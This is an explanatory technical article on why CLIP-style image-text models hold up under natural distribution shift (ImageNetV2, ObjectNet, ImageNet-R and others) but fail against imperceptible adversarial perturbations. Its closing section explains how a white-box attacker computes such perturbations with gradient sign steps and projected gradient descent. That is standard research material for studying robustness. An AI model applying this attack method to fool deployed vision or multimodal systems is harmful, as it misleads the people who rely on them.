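# Why CLIP-style image-text models withstand natural distribution shift but not adversarial attack

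## How image-text models classify images, and two meanings of "robust"

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that measures how well a text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The term "CLIP-style" covers CLIP and the models that other groups have since trained in the same way on other web data. Older image classifiers learn from photographs that people have sorted into a fixed list of categories. The standard collection is ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled training images, and a model trained on it can answer only with one of ImageNet's categories. With CLIP, the user supplies the categories by writing candidate descriptions in ordinary words, and the model picks the one that fits the image best.

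Other systems also use CLIP as a component. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), a paper on defending such models, mentions retrieval, object detection and segmentation among its uses. Chat systems that accept pictures, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, reuse the part of CLIP that processes images, unchanged, so they inherit its strengths and weaknesses. CLIP keeps much of its accuracy on sketches, renditions and newly collected photographs, where ImageNet classifiers lose theirs. But in *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found the original model "completely non-robust" against pixel changes too small to see.

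### Training on images and captions

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder φ turns an image x into a list of D numbers, and the text encoder ψ turns a text t into another list of the same length. These lists are called embeddings, and because they share one space it makes sense to ask how close a picture lies to a sentence. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

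$$\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) = \left\langle \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2},\ \frac{\psi(t)}{\|\psi(t)\|_2} \right\rangle$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect it.

The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), illustrates the training data with the caption "Pepper the aussie pup". The caption is whatever somebody wrote, so nobody had to assign the picture to a class called "dog". Training takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. It then raises the N cosines that belong to true pairs and lowers the other N² − N, which belong to mismatches. A batch of three gives nine cosines, three to raise and six to lower.

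*Mind the Gap* (2022) writes out the loss, the quantity that training drives down. Let u_i be the embedding of the i-th image and v_j that of the j-th caption, both scaled to length one. The image-to-text half of the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption out of the N in the batch. It grows when the matched pair moves closer together (a larger numerator) and when the mismatched captions move away from the image (a smaller denominator). The second half of the loss swaps the roles, using the probability that the model gives to the right image for each caption out of the N images. The full loss is the average of the two halves.

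The temperature τ sets how sharply differences in cosine similarity turn into differences in probability. CLIP learns τ during training, and according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), it starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 is the same as multiplying by 100, which is why people often describe CLIP as having a "logit scale" of 100.

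After training, images and captions occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* found that the gap exists before training and examined why training doesn't close it. The 2026 paper attributes the gap to the loss, which spreads embeddings out and, when images and captions have separate encoders, also pushes the two groups apart. On either account, a good caption can have a cosine far below 1 with its image. The absolute value therefore means little, and the model classifies an image by comparing its cosines with the different captions.

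### From captions to labels

To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes one prompt t_k for each of K classes, typically "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on. The model's answer is the class whose prompt lies closest to the image:

$$f(x) = \underset{k=1,\dots,K}{\arg\max}\ \cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))$$

This is called zero-shot classification because the model has seen no training examples for the task. The prompts stay the same for every image, so each class is a fixed direction in the space. As Schlarmann and colleagues point out, once the class list is chosen, the image encoder alone determines the classifier. To change the label by altering the image, someone has to move φ(x) closer to another class's direction.

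How far does it have to move? Suppose a photograph of a dog has a cosine of 0.28 with the "dog" prompt and 0.22 with the "cat" prompt. In angles, that is about 73.7 degrees against 77.3. Multiplying by 100 gives scores of 28 and 22, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{22}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6}} \approx 0.998$$

The model looks almost certain, but its confidence depends on a gap of only 0.06 between the dog and cat cosines. If a change to the image closes that gap, the two classes tie at 50% each, and any further shift toward "cat" flips the label. For example, if the dog cosine falls from 0.28 to 0.245 and the cat cosine rises from 0.22 to 0.255, the model answers "cat" with a probability of 0.73.

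The high confidence comes from the scale of 100, which doesn't affect which class scores highest. At 0.07, the temperature at the start of training, the same two cosines would give "dog" a probability of only 0.70. A high probability from CLIP is therefore poor evidence that the image is far from a decision boundary.

Gaps of this size are common. In an example from the usage notes in OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository, the model compares a picture of a diagram with three candidate texts and assigns a probability of 0.993 to "a diagram" and 0.004 to "a dog". Inverting the softmax shows that the cosine similarity for "a diagram" is only about 0.055 higher. In a second example, with a hundred class names, "snake" gets 65% and "turtle" 12%, a difference in cosine similarity of less than 0.02.

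### Average case and worst case

People call a classifier "robust" for two different reasons, and the word hides how little they have in common.

The first concerns a change in where the images come from. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reserve the term natural distribution shift for test sets of unmodified images. A shift is synthetic, in their usage, if somebody has altered existing images in order to test robustness. A natural shift might consist of household objects in unusual positions, or of new photographs that researchers gathered by repeating the recipe for an old test set. The score is plain accuracy on the new images. (Researchers often correct it for accuracy on the standard test set, which gives a quantity called effective robustness.)

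The second meaning of "robust" is resistance to an attacker who alters images to cause errors. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation from a permitted set, so one successful perturbation makes the image count as an error.

Write P for the distribution behind the standard test set, Q for some other distribution of real images, and 1{·} for a function that equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. For an image x with correct label y, the two scores are:

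$$A_{\text{shift}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\,\big]$$

$$A_{\text{robust}}(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\,\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\,\Big]$$

Both lines average over images, but the second averages each image's minimum over all perturbations δ no larger than a budget ε. That minimum is 1 only if no permitted δ produces a wrong answer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) applies the same worst-case approach to training, minimising the average of the largest loss that an attacker can cause at each image. CLIP's training instead minimises the ordinary average loss, over the image-text pairs as they came from the web.

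Natural shift and adversarial attack differ in who picks the test images. Under natural shift, photographers and artists make the images, and researchers assemble them into a test set. Typically, these people know nothing about the model that will be tested, and every model is tested on the same set. Under attack, an adversary picks the test image after the model is finished, separately for each image, and solely to find an error.

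Suppose a model correctly classifies all but one of a million permitted variants of each test image. Its accuracy on variants drawn at random is 99.9999%, but its robust accuracy is zero, because an image counts as correct only if the model classifies every permitted variant correctly.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows the same thing happening in a simple linear model. The model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who may change each value by ε can move the score by εmn by raising every value with a positive weight and lowering every value with a negative one. If the changes have random signs, most of them cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude the score typically moves by εm√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's perturbation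 moves the score about 390 times as far as a random one of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for this to matter.

Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images, because the permitted perturbations include no change at all. The definitions set no such limit between robust accuracy on P and accuracy on Q, so a model could score well on either one and badly on the other.

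A few tests don't fit neatly under either meaning of "robust". ImageNet-A consists of real photographs chosen because one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified them. That selection is adversarial, but it was done only once and against one fixed model. For any other model the set is simply a hard sample, and Taori and colleagues count it as a natural shift. They also count as natural a test that scores each classifier on its worst frame in a stretch of video, since the score takes a minimum over frames but the images are unmodified. Images with artificial fog, blur or noise are synthetic, but evaluation on them averages over types and severities, and as Croce and colleagues note, no attacker is trying to change the answer.

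Reported accuracy under natural shift is also easier to trust than reported robust accuracy. The former is an ordinary sample estimate, and more images make it more precise. Robust accuracy depends on the minimum in the second formula, which is NP-hard to compute exactly even for a network with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted perturbation causes an error, but this bound is often far too low.

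### What a budget means for a pixel

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value in the image. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets an attacker alter every pixel at once, provided no value changes by more than ε. Ordinary digital images store red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1, so budgets are written as fractions of 255, where 1/255 is one step on the original scale.

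| Budget ε | Largest change to a colour value | Range open to a value of 120 | Share of the full scale | Colours open to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 step | 119 to 121 | 0.4% | 27 |
| 4/255 | 4 steps | 116 to 124 | 1.6% | 729 |
| 8/255 | 8 steps | 112 to 128 | 3.1% | 4,913 |

The last column counts the whole-number combinations of red, green and blue available to a pixel whose values are not near either end of the scale. Even the smallest budget allows three choices for each of a picture's 150,528 values. The number of permitted variants of one picture therefore has more than 70,000 digits, so they can't be checked one by one.

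Researchers choose budgets small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues use 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of much smaller images. Robustness at 1/255 is arguably close to the least one could ask of a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that an 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than one step, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to them.

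The ℓ∞ budget is a crude model of human perception. Shifting a high-contrast photograph one pixel to the left can change some pixel values along the edges by nearly the full scale, yet a person sees no difference. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations within such a budget necessary but not sufficient. Some effective attacks ignore the budget altogether. Typographic attacks write a misleading word into the scene, and adversarial patches fill a small area with unrestricted pixels. The budget does define the attacker's task precisely, so when two laboratories report robust accuracy at 4/255, their results at least refer to the same task.

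### What the attacker can see

The minimum in the definition is the same for every attacker, but how close an attacker gets to it depends on their access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual levels of access in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can use them to compute which change to each pixel raises the loss fastest. A transfer attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and then tries it on a target whose weights are hidden. An attacker with query access sends images to the target and adjusts them based on its outputs, which may contain confidence scores or only the final label.

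White-box results give the tightest estimate of robust accuracy, so researchers report them even for systems whose weights are secret. CLIP's weights are public, and OpenAI's software package downloads them to the user's machine.

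## What CLIP's robustness to natural shift consists of

OpenAI tested CLIP in 2021 on seven test sets of natural distribution shift. Taori and colleagues had already tested many ImageNet models on these sets, and later studies of CLIP mostly use the same ones.

### The test sets

| Test set | What it contains | How its makers collected it | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs | Repeated the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set, with small differences in the crowdsourcing | 1,000 |
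| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | Gathered only sketches of ImageNet's classes | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, patterns and other renditions | Gathered only renditions | 200 |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of everyday objects | Had crowd workers vary the background, rotation and viewpoint at random | 113 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites | Kept only the images that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 200 |
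| ImageNet-Vid | 1,109 video frames, each with its neighbours | Had people check that neighbouring frames look alike | 30 broad classes |
| Youtube-BB | 2,530 video frames, each with its neighbours | The same | 24 broad classes |

People lose almost no accuracy on these sets, so an ideal classifier shouldn't either. Human annotators score about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set. A later check of ObjectNet found questionable labels, but Taori and colleagues report that accuracy still dropped substantially after allowing for them.

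Scores on different test sets are not directly comparable. Choosing among ImageNet-R's 200 classes is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, so a model can score higher on ImageNet-R even if paintings are no easier for it to classify than photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each score with accuracy on ImageNet test images from the same classes.

The images in ImageNet-A are often called "natural adversarial examples", although they are unmodified photographs. The dataset was filtered to keep images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. For models more accurate than that, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A low ImageNet-A score may mean only that a model resembles the ResNet-50 used for filtering.

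Each video set has two scores, one for a central frame and one for the frame the model does worst on out of the central frame and up to 20 similar neighbours. The CLIP results below are averages of the two scores.

### Accuracy beyond the trend

Better ImageNet models also do better on shifted images, so a high score on ImageNetV2 might reflect nothing more than a good classifier. Taori and colleagues plotted 78 models that had trained on ImageNet with no special measures for robustness. Accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95). They call the fitted trend β and define the effective robustness of a model f as

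$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. A model on the trend has ρ = 0. The fit is a straight line after converting each accuracy p to the logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1−p)), because that scale gave the best fit.

Suppose the trend for some shift is that the odds of a correct answer halve, a slightly larger drop than on ImageNetV2. A model with 80% standard accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so the trend predicts odds of 2 to 1 on the shifted set, or 66.7% accuracy. A model with 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the trend predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Taori and colleagues give the example of two models, one that scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set, and another that scores 90% and 76%. On this trend, the first has an effective robustness of +8.3 points and the second −5.8, although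 the second is more accurate on both test sets.

Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. Take a model that scores 80% and 66.7%, exactly on the trend, and replace half its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes. Its accuracies fall to about 40% and 33.3%. The trend predicts 25% for a model at 40%, so this ruined classifier has an effective robustness of +8.3 points. Taori and colleagues guard against such cases with a second quantity, relative robustness, which is simply the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes:

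$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Here f is the model before the intervention and f′ is the model after it. For the half-random classifier, τ is −33.3 points. An intervention is worthwhile only if both numbers are positive.

Before CLIP, very little passed that test on newly collected photographs. Training on far more data helped most, but a network trained on 300 million extra images reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same images showed no benefit.

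### OpenAI's comparison with a ResNet-101

OpenAI's researchers compared their best CLIP model, used zero-shot from class names alone, with a ResNet-101, an older convolutional model trained with supervision on ImageNet. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet, so if the ResNet-101 lies close to the trend, the difference in their accuracy on a shifted set is roughly CLIP's effective robustness.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference |
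|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.2% | +74.5 |

The largest difference is on ImageNet-A, which includes only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. This selection especially disadvantages the ResNet-101, which has a similar architecture. The smallest difference is on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet.

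The often-repeated claim that CLIP shrinks the "robustness gap" by up to 75% comes from results like these. The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet, restricted to matching classes, and its average accuracy on the seven shifted sets. The ResNet-101 averages 39.8% on the shifted sets, an error rate of about 60%. OpenAI's researchers report that this is five times its error rate on the matching parts of ImageNet, which implies an ImageNet error rate of about 12% and a gap of about 48 points. Closing 75% of that gap would leave about 12 points. The 75% figure is the best result among the CLIP models.

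Some of the gain comes from the class names. The video sets use broad classes, but an ImageNet classifier can only answer with ImageNet's narrow ones, so researchers pool "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" to get "person" in Youtube-BB. CLIP can take the word "person" as a prompt. It averages 91.9% on Youtube-BB with that set's own class names, while a version with a fixed ImageNet output layer gets 65.9%. OpenAI's researchers found no significant difference on the video sets between that version and zero-shot CLIP with ImageNet's class names. So roughly 26 points on Youtube-BB come from using the right class names. That is an advantage of the method, but it has little to do with how well the model handles unfamiliar images.

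That fixed output layer came from another experiment, in which OpenAI's researchers kept CLIP's image encoder and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs using ImageNet's labelled training images. This raised accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but most of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared. On the four other sets of still images accuracy fell, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

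Much of that disappearance comes from the baseline β(acc₁), which rose with ImageNet accuracy while accuracy on the shifted images barely moved. On the halved-odds trend above, an increase in ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% raises the baseline by 13 points. The labelled images evidently taught the classifier cues that work only on ImageNet and on a set collected the same way. Zero-shot CLIP has no such advantage on ImageNet to lose under shift, so its gap looks smaller.

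A classifier fitted to just 16 labelled ImageNet images per class matches zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but is less accurate under shift. Both have the same baseline because their ImageNet accuracy is equal, so the arithmetic doesn't explain this gap. Fitting to ImageNet's images seems to reduce robustness somewhat.

### Where the gain lies

OpenAI's table matches models by ImageNet accuracy, so it compares a large CLIP model with a much weaker network. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) instead compares CLIP with supervised models of the same architecture. Its benchmark, RoZ (Robustness on Zero-shot), includes seven natural shifts, three synthetic shifts and eleven types of attack. Four of the six CLIP models it covers have a supervised counterpart. Two of these are ResNets and two are vision transformers (ViTs), a newer design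 that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

The table gives accuracies for ViT-B/16, the strongest of the four supervised models, followed by CLIP's lead in percentage points for each architecture.

| Test set | Supervised ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Lead, ViT-B/16 | Lead, ViT-B/32 | Lead, ResNet-101 | Lead, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.20% | 66.94% | −17.3 | −15.3 | −13.9 | −16.3 |
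| ImageNetV2 | 74.13% | 62.52% | −11.6 | −15.4 | −8.2 | −10.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 50.89% | 77.82% | +26.9 | +24.6 | +30.3 | +25.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.10% | 48.47% | +10.4 | +9.9 | +15.9 | +13.3 |
| ObjectNet | 51.12% | 53.45% | +2.3 | −0.2 | +11.6 | +4.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.64% | 49.39% | −1.3 | −2.3 | +26.7 | +21.9 |
| Youtube-BB | 64.76% | 64.07% | −0.7 | −2.6 | +8.7 | +6.6 |
| ImageNet-Vid | 81.79% | 80.26% | −1.5 | −3.7 | +8.5 | +4.8 |

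CLIP leads by a wide margin for all four architectures only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which consist of art and drawings. It is well behind on new photographs in the style of ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, CLIP has large leads with the ResNets but none against a supervised vision transformer. The supervised ResNet-50 scores 0.81% there because the images were filtered using the same kind of network. Wang and colleagues' own figures for the two vision transformers don't support their claim that CLIP improves relative robustness on every natural shift except ImageNetV2.

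CLIP has greater effective robustness than the supervised ViT-B/16. It loses 4.4 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the supervised model loses 10.1. On ImageNet-A, CLIP comes within 1.3 points of a model that beats it by 17 points on ImageNet. These figures help in judging which model learned more general features, but the supervised model is probably still the better choice for sorting ordinary photographs into ImageNet's categories.

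(The numbers aren't exact. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wang and colleagues give CLIP ViT-B/16 an ImageNet accuracy of 68.43%, not 66.94%. The discrepancy is too small to matter for ImageNet-R, but it is larger than several of the leads in the table.)

### Isolating the cause

CLIP differs from a supervised ImageNet model in many ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) tests five of these differences as possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of language in training, the use of prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. The study varied one at a time, holding the others as constant as possible, and checked whether the model left the ImageNet trend.

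The evidence on training set size comes from earlier work by Taori and colleagues, who trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the trend line. The same happened when they cut the number of classes. They cautioned that they had only tried sets smaller than ImageNet, and that size might matter beyond some threshold.

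The effect of language in training was harder to isolate, because no dataset had both ImageNet's labels and real captions for the same images. Fang and colleagues built one, called ImageNet-Captions. Many ImageNet images came from the photo site Flickr, and an old release of the full ImageNet collection listed the web address of every image. The team used those addresses to recover the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had written for 463,622 images in the standard training set. This text contains the name of the image's class in 94% of cases, so the captions carry the information a model needs.

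Fang and colleagues then trained two models with the same image encoder on the same pictures, one on the captions, as CLIP is trained, and the other on the labels, as an ordinary classifier. Both followed roughly the same trend on most of the shifts, far below OpenAI's CLIP. To test whether the gap arose because there were too few captions to teach the model much language, they started from OpenAI's finished text encoder, which had learned from all 400 million pairs, and trained only a new image encoder alongside it. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

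The converse experiment keeps the web images and removes nearly all the language. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. CLIP training on this set does produce effective robustness. They started with an image encoder trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of one picture as the same. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept the 1.7 million images whose captions matched exactly one class, discarded the captions and fine-tuned the network as a plain classifier.

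| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with images and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier has no text encoder at all, yet its effective robustness is similar to CLIP's.

Experiments also ruled out prompts and the loss as sources of CLIP's robustness. In more than a hundred runs, Fang and colleagues changed CLIP's prompts at test time, sometimes surrounding the class name with random words. Some versions raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would have, as with the half-random classifier above. This is compatible with a result from Wang and colleagues, who searched automatically for better prompts and saw the ViT-B/16 model's accuracy on ImageNet-R fall from 77.8% to 76.8%. To test the loss, Fang and colleagues evaluated several methods that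 use contrastive or related training on ImageNet's images without captions, and found little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation is the training distribution. Language contributes indirectly, because web images already come with captions, which makes it practical to train on pictures far more varied than ImageNet's.

The experiments are convincing about the role of language because the comparison on identical images is very direct. They are less convincing about larger models. The best model trained on the ordinary captions of ImageNet-Captions reaches 31.5% on ImageNet, and the YFCC models stay under 40%, about half the accuracy of OpenAI's best CLIP. Applying the conclusion to that model assumes that trend lines measured at low accuracy also hold at higher accuracy. "The training distribution" is also a broad explanation, since it doesn't identify which property of web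 images produces the robustness.

### Why more sources are not enough

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model that sees more kinds of images can handle more kinds of shift. They trained separate CLIP models on six public sources: Flickr photographs (YFCC), general web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions), selected Reddit forums (RedCaps), the stock-image site Shutterstock, and Wikipedia. Each dataset had 5 to 15 million image-text pairs, and every model used a ResNet-50 image encoder.

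No single source of training data was best on every test set. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and those trained on RedCaps, which consists mostly of photographs, had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Models trained on LAION, Conceptual Captions or Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line. Careful curation gave no general advantage, since models trained on Wikipedia's images did no better than those trained on barely filtered ones.

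Mixing two training sources dilutes the robustness of the better one rather than combining their strengths, which suggests that variety is not what makes a model robust. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting trend line lay between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs from both gave nearly the same line, and varying the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had the same effect as mixing the data. A simplified mathematical model of the training also reproduced the dilution.

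Adding a source can make a model less robust to a particular shift than training on the best single source would. In these experiments, robustness rises with the share of training images that suit the test, and using more sources does not seem to help by itself. This may not hold at the scale of OpenAI's training set, which had 400 million pairs, while most of these runs used at most 15 million. A set of 400 million pairs would contain many drawings even if they were only a small share of it.

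### Has CLIP already seen the shift?

Nguyen and colleagues' results strengthen a suspicion dating from the first tests, that CLIP's robustness reflects only the breadth of its training data. If CLIP handles sketches well because it trained on sketches, then ImageNet-Sketch is a distribution shift for an ImageNet model but not for CLIP. CLIP might then do no better than other models on kinds of images that are new to it.

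A fair amount of evidence supports the suspicion. CLIP's one consistent lead in the RoZ table is on art and drawings. OpenAI's researchers thought its ImageNet-R result probably reflected a large amount of creative content in the training data. Before CLIP, Taori and colleagues had found effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R in models trained on extra data, including networks trained on a billion Instagram images. They warned that those images might include renditions, but they could not find out how many.

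An extreme form of the suspicion is that the training set contains copies of the test images. OpenAI's researchers looked for such duplicates in 35 evaluation datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and the largest increase was 0.6 points. Duplicates are therefore a poor explanation for a lead of 25 points.

Wang and colleagues considered that analysis not rigorous enough because it assumes that the overlapping images otherwise resemble the rest of the test set. They removed every test image that closely resembled a training image and measured accuracy again. CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic set of images with altered textures. They concluded that data overlap accounts for CLIP's robustness under natural shift "at least in part".

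The test is weak evidence. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Wang and colleagues used YFCC as a stand-in, but the part of YFCC that CLIP trained on makes up only 3.7% of CLIP's training data. They therefore expect more overlap in the rest, which is possible but a guess. They also judged resemblance with one of CLIP's own image encoders. OpenAI's researchers had tried this and abandoned it because the encoder rated two different footballs as nearly identical and missed true duplicates that had been resized. Such a filter may well remove the typical, easy pictures of each class, and accuracy would then fall even if CLIP had memorised nothing. Running a supervised model on the same reduced test set would have shown whether the remaining images were harder. The comparison also concerns ImageNetV2, where CLIP has no lead over supervised models of the same design, so it doesn't explain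 CLIP's results on sketches and renditions.

ObjectNet provides the best evidence that CLIP's robustness doesn't come only from overlap between its training data and the test sets. ObjectNet's photographs date from after OpenAI assembled the training data, so none of them can be in it, and their odd angles and random backgrounds are unlike most photographs people post. The large CLIP model scores 72.3% on ObjectNet, against 32.6% for a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy. Scale and architecture seem to account for some of this gap, since CLIP's smaller ViT-B/16 leads its supervised counterpart by only 2.3 points. But the smaller CLIP model at least matches its counterpart despite an ImageNet accuracy 17 points lower, which overlap can't explain.

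The trend β is also a questionable baseline for CLIP. It comes from models trained on ImageNet, whose training data closely matches the standard test set but not the shifted one, while CLIP's training data closely matches neither. β therefore partly reflects the advantage that ImageNet models have on the standard test set, and a model without that advantage will tend to score above the trend. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as "in-distribution" for a model trained on the web, but they defend the measure by arguing that the change from one test set to the other hardly affects people, so it shouldn't affect a good model, whatever its training data. This works as a definition of the goal, but it doesn't make β a fair baseline. Comparisons at equal ImageNet accuracy have the same problem, since the advantage contributes to the supervised model's 76.2% but not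 to CLIP's.

Separating general competence from familiarity with sketches would require training on web images with the drawings removed, which none of the experiments above does. Researchers can, however, test the finished model on images that are rare on the web. OpenAI's team used MNIST, a classic collection of handwritten digits, and found almost no similar images in the training data. Zero-shot CLIP reached 88% accuracy, while logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple classifier, reached 92.5%. The comparison favours the simple classifier because it was trained on labelled digits. Still, OpenAI's researchers took the result as a sign that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalisation and instead gets around the problem by training on so much data that nearly everything is familiar.

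Results on artificially corrupted images support the same conclusion. RoZ includes ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet's test images. The supervised ViT-B/16 falls from 84.2% to an average of 60.1% (24.1 points), and CLIP ViT-B/16 falls from 68.4% to 43.9% (24.6 points). CLIP therefore loses about as much accuracy as the supervised model, although it loses less on new photographs. Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data contained no such corrupted images. That can't fully explain the result, because JPEG compression is common on the web and CLIP still loses more accuracy to it than the supervised model does (18.4 points against 14.6), whereas it loses less to fog (16.9 against 22.7).

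## Imperceptible perturbations with full access to the model

Random noise too faint to see barely changes CLIP's average accuracy. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added random changes of up to 4/255 to the test images of 16 datasets, and average accuracy went from 61.5% to 61.6%. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 10.7 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. When they computed the changes from CLIP's own weights and limited them to 1/255, average accuracy fell to 2.7%.

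### How the attack computes a perturbation

An attacker who has CLIP's weights runs the text encoder once on the K prompts and stores the embeddings, which stay fixed for the rest of the attack. CLIP is then an ordinary image classifier whose K output scores, or logits, are the cosines

$$f_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))$$

and, as Schlarmann and colleagues note, standard attacks on image classifiers work on it.

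To find a perturbation that changes the label, the attacker needs a quantity that grows as the answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. With CLIP's scale of 100, the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = 100\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k-\mathbf{1}\{k=y\}\big)\,\nabla_x f_k(x)$$

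Backpropagation computes this gradient as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The bracketed term is negative for the correct class, so increasing the loss lowers that class's cosine. For a wrong class, the term equals the class's probability, so the attack raises the cosines of the most probable wrong classes most.

In the two-class example of a dog photograph with cosines of 0.28 and 0.22, the brackets are −0.0025 for "dog" and +0.0025 for "cat". They are tiny because the model is confident, but this gives little protection because an attacker under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value.

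The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used in their work on adversarial training. It repeats one update:

$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_i + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_i,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π_ε cuts every entry of the perturbation back to the range from −ε to ε. Software also keeps the image between black and white. (The name says "descent", although this attack climbs the loss.)

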